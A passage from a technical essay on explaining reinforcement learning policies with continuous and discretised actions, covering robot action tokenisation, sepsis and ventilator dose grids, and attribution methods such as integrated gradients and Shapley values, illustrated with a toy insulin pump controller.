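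In another of their games, the agent learned accurate values only around the best actions. As with DDPG, a successful agent can therefore misestimate the value of an action it rejected, and explaining why it rejected that action would require knowing that value.

### When extreme actions are enough

Even two levels per joint can work for walking. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) replaced the usual Gaussian with a choice between the minimum and maximum of each action dimension, which control theorists call bang-bang control. With four learning algorithms, including PPO and SAC, the restricted policies generally matched the Gaussian ones on simulated tasks. On several tasks, the Gaussian policies also used mostly extreme values, although they could output anything in the range.

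Optimal control theory gives a reason. Let the action a lie between −1 and 1, and let k be the future benefit of each extra unit of action at this moment. The best action depends on what the reward charges for effort:

| Cost of effort | What the agent maximises | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| None | ka | 1 if k is positive, −1 if k is negative |
| Proportional to size | ka − \|a\| | 0 if k is between −1 and 1, otherwise an extreme |
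| Proportional to the square | ka − a² | k/2, limited to the range |

The first row applies when the action affects the system's motion proportionally, as a motor's torque often does. If effort isn't penalized, even a tiny benefit justifies full power. Intermediate actions are worthwhile only in the last row.

This matters for explanation because many standard benchmarks don't penalize effort, and a policy trained on one of them may apply full torque for that reason alone. Explaining in detail how the inputs determined the size of that torque would explain something that hardly affected the reward. Explaining the torque's direction and when it switches would be more informative.

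Real machines usually have a penalty for effort, since abrupt switching wastes energy and wears out parts. When Seyde and colleagues added a squared penalty to a task of swinging up and balancing a pendulum, the bang-bang policy kept incurring it after the pendulum was upright because it could not choose a small action. A pump limited to 0 and 5 units per hour would have a similar problem. To average 2.6, it would have to run at 5 for 52% of the time, and explaining why it was at 5 at a given moment would add little to anyone's understanding of the treatment.

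One compromise is to start with coarse bins and refine them during training. In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) trained agents that began with two levels per action dimension and moved to three, five and then nine. The coarse levels help the agent explore, and the finer ones let it move smoothly. On tasks that penalized effort, this worked better than keeping two or nine levels throughout. Two levels were a poor start when the actions set the speed of a robot arm, because a robot's body smooths out abrupt changes in acceleration more than abrupt changes in speed. On those tasks, an agent that grew from nine levels to 65 could outperform one with nine throughout.

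### Robot movements as tokens

Some robot policies use discrete actions because they are built on language models. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot commands. Many of these models produce a movement the way a language model produces text, choosing one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. The most common way to turn movements into tokens is to divide the range of each action dimension into 256 equal bins. For outputs between −1 and 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide, so binning loses little precision.

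The difficulty is the number of tokens. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) counts 700 for one second of shirt folding, since a two-armed robot has 14 action dimensions and receives 50 commands per second. Successive commands are nearly identical at that speed, so a model can predict most tokens by copying earlier ones and learns little else. *FAST* demonstrates this with a small model that had to draw a smooth curve through four given points. As the number of time steps increased from 25 to 800, with the same underlying curves, the model's errors grew until it just repeated the first value.

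Their alternative, FAST, compresses the movement before turning it into tokens. It describes each dimension's sequence of commands as a sum of cosine waves, as JPEG does for images. The slow waves capture the overall shape, and the fast ones capture sudden jumps. For example, pump rates of 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2 have wave coefficients of about 5.2, −0.89, 0 and −0.06 under a standard scaling. Multiplying these by ten and rounding gives 52, −9, 0 and −1, so nearly all the information is in the first two numbers. Another compression step, borrowed from language models, then merges common groups of these numbers into single tokens.

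FAST reduced the 700 tokens for shirt folding to 53. Policies trained with FAST learned the task, while those trained with ordinary bins had made no progress on it. When Pertsch and colleagues trained a general-purpose robot policy with FAST, it matched a diffusion version of the same model with one-fifth of the training computation. But it took about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, compared with 100 for the diffusion version.

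This delay is longer for robots with more joints. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *FASTer* that FAST can need 150 to 200 tokens for a two-second movement, which take about three seconds to generate. They instead train a neural network to describe movements with a fixed number of codes. The first codes give the rough shape of the movement and later ones correct the details. The model also predicts several codes at once.

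Compression makes the tokens harder to interpret. With ordinary bins, a token has a plain meaning, such as "joint 3 at 0.41 on the twelfth time step". A FAST token can stand for several wave coefficients belonging to different joints. In the pump example, changing −9 to 0 would alter all four rates, flattening the rising sequence to about 2.6 throughout. The model still gives a probability for every token in a finite vocabulary, but comparing the chosen token with the runner-up means little until someone decodes both into complete movements. Later tokens also depend on earlier ones, so explaining a single token may leave out the choice that mattered most.

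### The sepsis dose grid

In medicine, the best-known example of discretised doses is the AI Clinician, a system that suggests treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it on the records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). Every four hours, it chooses one of five dose levels for intravenous fluid and one of five for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, so there are 25 possible actions.

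| Level | Fluid (mL per 4 hours) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 2 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 3 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 4 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

*A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a grid is built. Level 0 means no drug, and each of the other four levels holds about a quarter of the non-zero doses in the records. This gives the agent a reasonable number of examples at each level, but the boundaries between levels reflect how often doctors gave each dose, not what the dose does to the patient.

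The top bin loses the most detail. Level 1 for fluid covers a range of about 50 mL, while level 4 has no upper limit, so 600 mL in four hours and two litres in four hours count as the same action. The agent cannot learn which is better, and no explanation of its policy can show why a patient should get one amount and not the other.

The grid also leaves out timing. The fluid level is based on the total over four hours, and the vasopressor level on the highest dose in that period. A patient who received a vasopressor at 0.3 µg per kg per minute for ten minutes is in the same vasopressor bin as one who received it for the full four hours.

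Some cells of the grid are much more common than others, even though the quartiles balance the non-zero levels. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, which uses the same kind of grid, clinicians gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time. The other four vasopressor levels, in all their combinations with fluid, account for the remaining 15%. A comparison between two high-dose cells may therefore look as precise as any other but rest on much less evidence.

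Other studies use different grids. *The Health Gym* has four levels of each drug, which makes 16 actions. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the same fluid levels as the AI Clinician, but in mL per hour instead of per four hours. This is probably a labelling mistake, but a reader who took it literally would think every amount was four times its actual size.

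### What "continuous" means in sepsis studies

In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), "continuous" refers to the description of the patient, not to the doses. Whereas the AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups, the model in this paper works directly with their measurements. It still chooses doses from a 5 × 5 grid, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020).

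Lin's team used DDPG, an algorithm designed for continuous actions, but changed the actor to output probabilities for the 25 cells. Its recommendation fell in the same cell as the clinician's dose in 31% of cases, compared with 13% for a Q-learning model. Mortality in the matching cases was 11.6% for the DDPG model and 14.2% for the Q-learning model. Two doses in the top fluid bin can match and still differ by more than a litre, although Lin and colleagues describe matches as the exact same dose. They acknowledge earlier criticism that the choice of bins, or differences between the patients, could produce a link like this between matching doses and survival.

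Changing the algorithm therefore does not remove the limits of the grid. Explanations of Lin's policy and of the AI Clinician can each compare 25 cells, but neither can justify a particular number of millilitres. A policy that output the dose directly could at least distinguish 600 mL from two litres, though estimating which was better would still require enough records of both.

### Turning a bin back into a dose

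When the policy recommends "level 3", someone still has to choose a dose between 180 and 530 mL for the pump to deliver, and that choice is part of the treatment. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the AI Clinician as producing a suggested dose, and the original evaluation checked whether patients had received fluid within 10 mL per hour or 10% of the suggestion. This check needs a single number for each bin, which the learned policy does not provide.

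Experiments on mechanical ventilation show that the conversion can matter a great deal. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) used the records of 12,572 patients to train policies that choose six ventilator settings. One setting, the control mode, is naturally discrete because the ventilator controls either volume or pressure. The other five are continuous: breathing rate, volume per breath, driving pressure, the pressure kept in the lungs between breaths (PEEP), and the percentage of oxygen in the air.

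Clinicians defined the bins for these settings. The bins allow 26,880 combinations, but only 1,870 occur in the records. Restricting the agent to those 1,870 removes many combinations that doctors avoid because they are dangerous. It also means the agent may not have chosen a combination for one of two reasons: it estimated a low value for that combination, or the combination was unavailable because no doctor in the records had used it. An explanation should not present the second reason as a medical judgement about the patient.

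Yousuf and colleagues also trained policies with *hybrid* actions. These policies output probabilities for the control mode and a Gaussian for each continuous setting, without bins. To measure the effect of binning, the researchers sorted one such policy's outputs into the clinicians' bins, then converted the bins back into numbers in four different ways. They scored the results with a model of how likely each combination of patient state and settings was in the original records. The scores are average log-likelihoods, and a higher score means the settings are closer to recorded practice.

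| How the bin becomes a number | Score |
|---|---|
| No binning (original output) | −0.38 |
| Most common value in the bin | −35.99 |
| Random draw centred on the most common value | −262.21 |
| Average value in the bin | −618.84 |
| Random draw from anywhere in the bin | −2,452.91 |

The choice of bin was the same in every binned case, so the differences come entirely from the conversion. They are plausibly large because doctors use certain settings repeatedly, so most other numbers in a bin are very unusual, and the average of two common settings may be one that nobody uses.

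These scores measure resemblance to past treatment, not harm to patients. Avoiding bins also does not guarantee a high score. Another of the team's hybrid policies used no binning and scored −38.13, about the same as the best conversion in the table. The researchers also tried to estimate how well patients would do under each conversion, but the estimates were far too high or did not converge for every method except the one that used the most common value. The test therefore shows that the conversion changes the treatment considerably, but not how much it changes the outcome.

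In a hospital, the system could display the bin and leave the exact setting to a clinician, who has information about the patient that the agent lacks. The lowest oxygen bin runs from 21% (the level in ordinary air) to 40%. Explaining why the policy chose that bin would not explain why the patient is getting 38% instead of 25%, because the clinician makes that decision. Yousuf's team also warn that showing a bin may steer clinicians towards a poor choice within it.

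### Where the edges lie

Discretisation gives explanations a finite list of alternatives, which continuous actions lack. If a policy was trained to choose among bins, an explanation can compare the chosen bin with every other one, as long as it also covers how the bin is converted into a dose. If the policy outputs a continuous dose and someone bins it only to make it easier to explain, the explanation describes a different policy from the one that runs.

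At glucose 200 and change +2, the toy controller delivers 2.6 units per hour, and without the rise it would deliver 1.6. Two engineers who each divide the range into low, medium and high could reach opposite conclusions about whether the rise changes the action, because one might place an edge between 1.6 and 2.6 while the other puts both rates in the same category.

| Bins (units per hour) | Bin at 2.6 | Bin without the rise (1.6) | Does the rise matter? | Smallest change in glucose that changes the bin |
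|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1.5, 1.5–3, 3–5 | Medium | Medium | No | About 20 mg/dL higher |
| 0–2, 2–4, 4–5 | Medium | Low | Yes | About 30 mg/dL lower |

With the first set of bins, an explanation would suggest that the rise had no effect on the chosen dose and that the controller was close to choosing a high one. With the second set, it would suggest that the rise determined the choice and that the controller was close to choosing a low dose. Each explanation is correct about its binned rule, but in both cases the rise adds 1.0 unit per hour to the actual rate, which changes smoothly across every bin edge.

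Narrower bins reduce this problem. With 51 levels, removing the rise would lower the dose by ten levels wherever the bin edges lay. But the list of alternatives would then be too long to go through one by one, and most neighbouring doses would differ by too little to matter to a clinician.

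## Why explanation methods for discrete actions fail on continuous ones

Explanation methods for discrete actions usually start from a list of each action's probability or Q-value. They then calculate which inputs raised the probability of the chosen action, or how much worse the alternatives would have been. A policy that outputs a continuous action, such as a rate, has no such list. Without it, some of these calculations give zero in every state, while others still work.

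### No exact action has a probability

Beechey and colleagues explain a discrete choice by dividing its probability among the inputs. In their road-sign example, a car turns right with probability 0.5 when it cannot see the sign and with probability 1 when it can. If the car follows only the arrow, the arrow gets credit for the whole increase of 0.5, and the distance on the sign gets none.

Suppose the toy pump draws its rate from a Gaussian with a mean of 2.6 units per hour and a standard deviation of 0.2. The probability of drawing any exact rate, including 2.6, is zero. Each rate has a density instead, which at the mean is 1/(0.2 × √(2π)), or about 2.0. This density cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1. It also changes with the units. If the rate were in units per minute, the same policy would have a density of about 120 at the same rate.

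Ranges of rates do have probabilities. This pump delivers between 2.5 and 2.7 units per hour about 38% of the time, and between 2.4 and 2.8 about 68% of the time. But someone has to choose the width of the range, and the policy provides no basis for that choice.

Another option is to divide the density of 2.6 with a given input by its density without that input, which cancels the units. Without the rise in glucose, the mean would be 1.6. The rate of 2.6 would then be five standard deviations from the mean, and its density would be about 270,000 times lower. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the density would be only about 7 times lower. The rise adds 1.0 unit per hour in both cases, so the ratio depends heavily on the policy's randomness, which may serve only for exploration during training.

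For these reasons, when actions are continuous, Beechey and colleagues divide the mean action among the inputs. This method also suits policies like TD3's, which output one fixed rate and have no probability density.

### No list of alternatives

Researchers call the alternative in a "why this rather than that?" question a *foil*. With discrete actions, the agent's second choice is an obvious foil. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) compares the future states that a simulated taxi agent expects after its best and second-best actions. In one case, the comparison revealed two different but equally good plans.

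The toy critic, Q = 10 − (a − 2.6)², has no second-best rate, because for any other rate there is always one closer to 2.6. A rate of 2.601 is worth one millionth less than 2.6, and the difference for 2.6001 is smaller still, so comparing 2.6 with either would explain little. A clinician can supply a more useful foil, such as 2.0 or the previous rate, but the explanation then depends on that choice.

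Even when the list of actions is finite, it isn't always clear which alternatives to consider. A Go player can have hundreds of legal moves, and Dong and colleagues point out that an earlier method for discrete actions picked its alternatives by rule of thumb.

Continuous actions also lack a natural threshold at which two actions count as different. The method of Elashkin and Grumberg searches for connected states in which the action stays exactly the same. In the toy controller, the states that produce exactly 2.6 form a line:

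| Glucose | Change | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 225 | +1 | 2.6 |
| 200 | +2 | 2.6 |
| 175 | +3 | 2.6 |

A doctor would see the first and last of these as quite different. The set also leaves out a reading of 201 with a change of +2, which is almost the same as the third. Whole areas of states share one action only where the controller clips its output, at 0 or 5.

An engineer can fix this by treating nearby rates as the same action. If the threshold for counting two rates as different is 0.1, a 5 mg/dL change in glucose is enough to change the action, but if the threshold is 0.5, it takes 25 mg/dL. Whether the controller was "close to a different decision" therefore depends on the threshold as much as on the controller. A sensible threshold might be the smallest difference in dose that affects a patient, but this has to come from medical knowledge because the policy doesn't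 contain it. Dong and colleagues avoid the threshold by measuring the distance between doses.

### Measuring how much a decision matters

Nobody can watch everything an agent does, so some methods pick out the moments when its choice matters most. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score each state by

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

and make short clips around the states with the highest scores. They tested this on agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, where the player has at most four moves. Forty participants saw clips of two agents and chose the one they wanted to play for them. They picked the better agent more often with these clips than with randomly chosen ones. The method is still in use as a baseline for newer ones, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025). VIPER, a method for turning policies into decision trees, uses a similar gap to decide which states matter most.

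Other measures compare the best action with the alternatives. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) subtracts the average Q-value from the highest, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) subtracts the second-highest.

SARFA, which Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Explain Your Move*, uses Q-values to find the inputs behind a particular action. In chess, it removes one piece at a time and recalculates the values of all the moves. A formula called softmax turns these values into shares that add up to 1:

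P(a) = e^Q(s, a) / (sum of e^Q(s, a′) over all actions a′)

Let Δp be the drop in the chosen move's share when a piece is removed. A second softmax leaves out the chosen move, and D measures how much the shares of the other moves change. With K = 1/(1 + D), the piece's score is

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A piece scores high when it supports the chosen move without much affecting the other moves. In a test with forty chess players, accuracy on puzzles was 72% with SARFA's highlights and 57% with none. Highlights from an older method lowered it to 41%, so poorly chosen highlights can be worse than none.

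The toy critic shows what happens to these measures as a list of rates gets finer:

| Measure | Four settings (0, 1, 2, 3) | 51 levels | Any rate from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 6.60 | 6.76 | 6.76 |
| Best minus average | 2.30 | 2.18 | 2.09 |
| Best minus second-best | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Softmax share of the best | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0 |

If the critic's values change smoothly with the rate, the last two measures shrink to zero in every state, so they cannot distinguish important decisions from trivial ones.

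The first two still work, but "best minus worst" depends on the pump's limits. If the pump could deliver up to 10 units per hour, the score would jump from 6.76 to about 55, because the worst rate would be 10. Amir and Amir noted that their measure may not make sense when there are many actions, because agents never consider the worst one. They suggested using the variance of the Q-values instead, and Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020) did so in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*. A program can estimate an average or a variance from randomly drawn rates, without searching for the best or worst.

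Replacing SARFA's shares with densities doesn't fix it, because the score then depends on the unit used for the rate. Suppose that removing the rise in glucose moves the toy critic's peak from 2.6 to 1.6. Ignoring the pump's limits, Δp is then about 0.36 and K is 0.5, so the rise scores 0.42. With rates in units per minute, Δp becomes 21 and the score becomes 0.98. SARFA's second softmax also loses its purpose. Leaving out the single rate 2.6 changes nothing, because 2.599 and 2.601 remain, and an input that supports 2.6 supports them too.

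### Searching where the critic has no experience

With continuous actions, finding the best and worst ones requires searching the whole range. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) calls the search for the best action infeasible. The actor's output can be used instead, but it only approximates the best action. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) describes tasks in which the critic has several peaks and the actor gets stuck on a low one. One is balancing a pendulum when some ranges of action are unsafe. A standard agent doesn't learn to find the worst action, so that requires a separate search.

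Better optimisation can help. *CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) finds the exact maximum of a neural network critic with mixed-integer programming, a standard method for optimisation problems that include yes-or-no choices. The same method could find the minimum by reversing the critic's sign.

But an exact search can find the wrong answer if the critic is wrong. Suppose the toy agent has only tried rates between 1.6 and 3.6, and its critic continues in a straight line outside that range. The critic's value for a rate of 0 would then be 5.8 instead of 3.24. This error, at a rate the agent never tried, would alone reduce "best minus worst" from 6.76 to 4.2.

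Real critics have this problem too. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examined agents trained on fixed datasets. The recorded actions averaged about 60–80% of the maximum size, but the critic's highest-rated actions were almost always at the edge of the allowed range. *Distributions as Actions* (2025) reports a similar problem in a one-step task with a critic that scores whole distributions of actions. The critic was accurate for the policy's own distribution but not for others.

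Huang and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't use the critic. They call a state critical when the policy's entropy is below a threshold, meaning that the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This works for continuous actions without bins, whereas their Q-value measure applies only "after discretization". But they found the Q-value measure more reliable, because when actions are limited to a range, a policy trained to be random can have high entropy and still almost always produce the same action. For example, a pump policy with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 has high entropy, but if the pump clips rates at 5, it delivers exactly 5 more than 99.8% of the time.

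*IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) measures confidence on a scale from −1 to 1, using entropy for discrete actions and a measure of the distribution's spread for continuous ones. For Hopper, a one-legged robot whose policy sets three joint torques, confidence in the foot's torque peaked at about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where the foot has little effect. This pattern is sensible, but the width of a policy's distribution can also reflect how the policy was trained.

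*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes how StateMask trains a second network to learn when random actions can replace the agent's without much effect on the final reward. The remaining steps count as critical. This avoids comparing Q-values, but someone still has to choose the range of random dose rates. A range from 0 to 5 would make more steps look critical than a range within 0.5 of the usual rate.

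### Outputs that act together

A policy controlling a robot arm outputs several numbers at once, and their combined effect often matters more than any one of them. Suppose the arm has two joints and is lifting a cup of water, and the tilt of the cup is the sum of the two joint angles. To lift the cup without spilling, the policy raises one angle by 10 degrees and lowers the other by 10.

An explanation that covers each joint separately describes two large movements but leaves out that they cancel out to keep the cup level. Foils have the same problem. "Why not leave the second joint where it was?" sounds like a small change, but it would tilt the cup by 10 degrees because the first joint would still move. A useful foil would have to change both joints together, for example by lifting the cup half as far. Two outputs can change in infinitely many combinations, whereas a single dose can only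 go up or down.

### Why continuous actions can be easier to explain

Each continuous action reveals more about the policy than a choice from a short list. The toy controller's formula has three unknown numbers: a weight for glucose, a weight for its change, and a constant. Three observed rates are enough to find all of them, as long as none is clipped:

| Glucose | Change | Rate | Is the rate above 2? |
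|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +2 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 200 | 0 | 1.6 | No |
| 175 | +3 | 2.6 | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the change, so each unit of change adds 0.5. Subtracting the effect of the change from the third row leaves 1.1, compared with 1.6 at glucose 200, so each mg/dL adds 0.02. The constant is then −2.4, which matches the original formula. Someone who saw only the yes-or-no column could not work out the formula, because a rule that ignored glucose and checked only whether the change was above +1 would give the same three answers.

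A neural network rarely follows one formula everywhere, but simple formulas may fit it well in separate regions. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues therefore use if-then rules, each with its own formula fitted by ordinary least squares, the most basic form of regression. On nine control tasks, their models were smaller than those of competing methods and imitated the original policies more closely. Regression also takes into account how close a prediction is, so an output of 2.5 is nearly right when the policy outputs 2.6, whereas picking setting 2 when the policy picks setting 3 is the wrong action.

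Engineers can also read the slopes of a continuous policy the way they read the settings of a conventional controller. The toy controller's slope with respect to glucose is 0.02 units per hour for each mg/dL. This is its proportional gain, one of the numbers engineers adjust when tuning a PID controller. A program can also calculate the slopes of a neural network policy at any state. If a policy lowered the insulin rate as glucose rose, the slope would be negative, and engineers could see the fault without a foil or a critic. But a slope describes only small changes around one state. At glucose 330 and change +2, the toy controller's slope is zero because the rate is clipped at 5, even though high glucose is the main reason for that rate.

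A continuous action can also change only slightly when the input changes slightly. Suppose the toy pump had to round its rate to a whole number, and glucose was rising by 2 mg/dL per reading. At glucose 194 the formula gives 2.48, which rounds to 2, and at 196 it gives 2.52, which rounds to 3. Explaining the extra unit per hour would mean attributing it to a difference of 2 mg/dL, which could easily be sensor noise. Without rounding, the two rates differ by only 0.04 units per hour.

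This last advantage depends on the policy being smooth, which a continuous output doesn't guarantee. Seyde and colleagues found that some policies that could output any torque mostly switch between the extremes. A small change in such a policy's inputs can therefore reverse the action.

### Separating continuity from other causes

Some of these difficulties disappear when the pump has only one output and an engineer divides its range into levels. The zero-probability problem is one of them, because it is due to continuity. With 51 levels and the Gaussian described earlier, the level at 2.6 has a probability of about 20%, so it again makes sense to ask what raised that probability.

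Continuity only partly explains the missing threshold, because neighbouring doses on any long, ordered list can also be too similar for the difference to matter.

Searching for the best and worst actions is hard mainly when actions have many dimensions. For a single dose, a program can evaluate the critic at 501 evenly spaced rates in very little time, and it would miss the toy critic's peak by at most 0.005 units per hour. For seven joints with 51 levels each, it would have to evaluate about 900 billion combinations. It is therefore reasonable to call the search infeasible for a robot arm, but not for an insulin pump.

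Coupling between outputs also comes from having several action dimensions, even when each one is discrete. Sequeira and Gervasio studied an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II that gives a separate order to each of four types of unit. It chooses each order from a finite list, but an attack by one type may make sense only if another type attacks too.

The more often a policy acts, the less a single action can matter. In Dong and colleagues' insulin example, the policy sets a new dose every three minutes. The difference between 2.6 and 1.6 units per hour amounts to 0.05 units of insulin over three minutes, compared with a full unit over an hour. Because Q(s, a) assumes that the policy takes over again at the next step, frequent control makes the Q-values of different rates similar in every state. Discrete actions have the same problem. Sequeira and Gervasio found that their agent's confidence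 was low on average in the Atari game Breakout, even though it had only four actions. They explain that moving the paddle left or right has an impact only when the paddle hits the ball. For an insulin pump, it may be more useful to ask what would happen if it kept a different rate for an hour.

Delayed effects are common with both discrete and continuous actions. A chess move may help only many moves later, and insulin can take hours to act. A delay makes it harder to tell whether 2.6 was a good rate, but not which inputs produced it, because the toy controller calculates the rate from the current glucose reading and the latest change.

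## Attributing an action to the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output, which has to be a number. A dose is already a number, so an engineer can apply attribution to it without choosing a foil or dividing the range into bins. For discrete actions, the engineer usually has to use the probability of an action instead. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, note that adding up discrete actions isn't meaningful. An engineer can average doses of 1.6 and 2.6 units per hour to get 2.1, but can't do the same with "left" and "right". The harder choices for a continuous action are which number to explain and what to compare it with.

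### Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which lists the slope of the output with respect to each input. For the toy controller at glucose 200 and change +2, the slopes are 0.02 for glucose and 0.5 for its change. The glucose level contributes 1.6 of the 2.6 units per hour, so the change is not 25 times as important even though its slope is 25 times as large. The slopes differ so much because glucose varies by hundreds of mg/dL, while the change between two readings is usually a few.

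Multiplying each slope by its input's distance from a reference state puts both inputs on the same scale. If the reference is a glucose of 120 and a change of 0, the product is 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 for glucose and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 for the change. When the policy is linear between the reference and the current state, this product matches the results of the more elaborate methods below.

This method fails when the output reaches a limit. At glucose 400 and change +4, the toy formula gives 7.6 and the controller clips it to 5, so both slopes and both products are zero. The zeros are correct and even useful, since with the change held at +4, the rate would not drop until glucose fell below 270. But a clinician who saw two zeros on a display could easily conclude that neither input mattered.

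### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the slopes along a straight line from the reference x′ to the current state x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

At a reference glucose of 150 and change of 0, the toy controller delivers 0.6. Along the line from there to 400 and +4, the rate climbs steadily for the first 63% of the way and then stays at 5. Glucose accounts for 250 × 0.02 × 0.63, or about 3.14, of the increase, and the change accounts for 4 × 0.5 × 0.63, or about 1.26. Together they make 4.4, the difference between 5 and 0.6.

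The result depends on the reference. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025), which uses integrated gradients in robot planning, chooses a "null input" for which the network's output is about zero. The toy controller has many such inputs, including a steady 120 and a steady 70. For the patient at 200 and +2, the reference at 120 attributes 1.6 to glucose and 1.0 to the change, while the reference at 70 attributes 1.88 and 0.72. Both attributions are correct for their reference. For a clinician, a reference with a medical meaning, such as a steady reading in the middle of the target range, would be more sensible than one chosen for its output.

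### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint result among the players. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, so each party gets a third of the credit for a successful vote, even though their sizes differ.

To explain a policy, treat the inputs as the players. Let v(C) be the output when only the inputs in a set C, called a coalition, are known. The Shapley value of input i is

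φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum covers every coalition C that leaves out input i. |C| is the number of inputs in C, and n is the total number of inputs. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. The second is what i adds when it joins C. With two inputs, the fraction is one half for each of the two possible coalitions.

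For the clipped dose, with the same reference of 150 and 0 standing in for whatever is unknown, there are four coalitions:

| Known inputs | Glucose used | Change used | Formula gives | Rate delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Change | 150 | +4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Glucose | 400 | 0 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Both | 400 | +4 | 7.6 | 5 |

Glucose adds 4.4 if it comes first and 2.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3.4. The change adds 2.0 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.0. The two values also sum to 5 − 0.6 = 4.4.

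| Method | Glucose | Change | What a clinician learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | A slightly different reading would not alter this dose |
| Integrated gradients | 3.14 | 1.26 | How the extra 4.4 units would build up if both inputs rose together from the reference |
| Shapley values | 3.4 | 1.0 | How much each input adds, averaged over the order in which they become known |

A clinician might well ask whether the dose would have been lower if glucose had been steady, and none of the three directly shows this. The dose would not have been lower, because glucose alone already takes the rate to 5. The Shapley value of 1.0 for the change is an average of 2.0 and 0, so it isn't the amount by which the dose would fall without the rise.

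### Before or after the limit

Another way to explain the clipped dose is to attribute the formula's result before clipping, then subtract what the pump's limit removes. The glucose level contributes 5.0, its rise contributes 2.0, and the limit removes 2.6. The total is still 4.4, but the clinician can now see that the formula's dose was much higher than the pump could give. The same approach works for policies that squash their output with tanh, as SAC does. An explanation can attribute the value the network computed before the tanh or the squashed value that reached the motor.

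The exponential conversion in Sarkar's controller makes the choice matter even far from a limit. Suppose one input raises the network's output from 0.2 to 0.8 and a second raises it by another 0.2. The second input accounts for a quarter of the change in output. The two inputs' effects add up inside the network, but the conversion makes each input's effect on the insulin rate depend on the other. With a maximum rate of 5 units per hour and a steepness of 4, the second input would add only 0.25 units per hour on its own, but it adds 2.75 on top of the first. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 1.5 units per hour, or 31% of the change in the insulin rate.

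Sarkar's fixed safety rules can also change the dose. If glucose is near or below 100 mg/dL and falling by more than about 2 mg/dL per minute, the rules cancel everything except background insulin. Attributing the network's output would then explain a dose that the patient never received. To explain the delivered dose, an engineer has to run the network and the rules as one function, so that the analysis attributes the cancellation to the falling glucose.

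### The continuous policy game

The toy example filled in unknown inputs from a single reference patient. Beechey and colleagues instead define coalition values using the states the agent visits under its policy. They consider a Gaussian policy in which the mean μ(s) depends on the state but the variance does not, and attribute the mean action to the inputs. In their continuous policy game, the players are the inputs, and the value of a coalition is the expected action given only the inputs in it.

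Shapley values are the only way of dividing the credit for an action among the inputs that satisfies four axioms of fairness. *Efficiency* means that the shares add up to the difference between the expected action with every input known and with none known. *Linearity* means that if a policy's mean is a weighted average of two other policies' means, each input's share is the same weighted average of its shares in those policies. *Symmetry* gives equal shares to two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition, or set of known inputs, and *nullity* gives nothing to an input that never adds anything. This result doesn't rule out the integrated gradients above, because the axioms concern only the coalition values, whereas integrated gradients use the states in between.

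The rule that gives each coalition its value, called the characteristic function, is

μ̃ₛ(C) = E[μ(S) | S_C = s_C] = Σ p(s′ | s_C) μ(s′)

Here s_C is the current values of the known inputs, and p(s′ | s_C) is the fraction of the time the agent is in state s′ when those inputs have those values. The value of "glucose only" at 400 is the average of the mean rates the controller gave every time the reading was 400 while it was running. Beechey and colleagues prove that this average approximates the full policy's mean with less squared error than any other function that uses only the known inputs.

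They give no worked example with continuous actions because it would require estimating how often the policy visits each part of a continuous state space, which they leave outside the scope of their work. This difficulty comes mainly from the continuous states rather than the continuous dose. A reading of exactly 400.0 with a given history may never occur twice in the records, even for a pump with only four settings.

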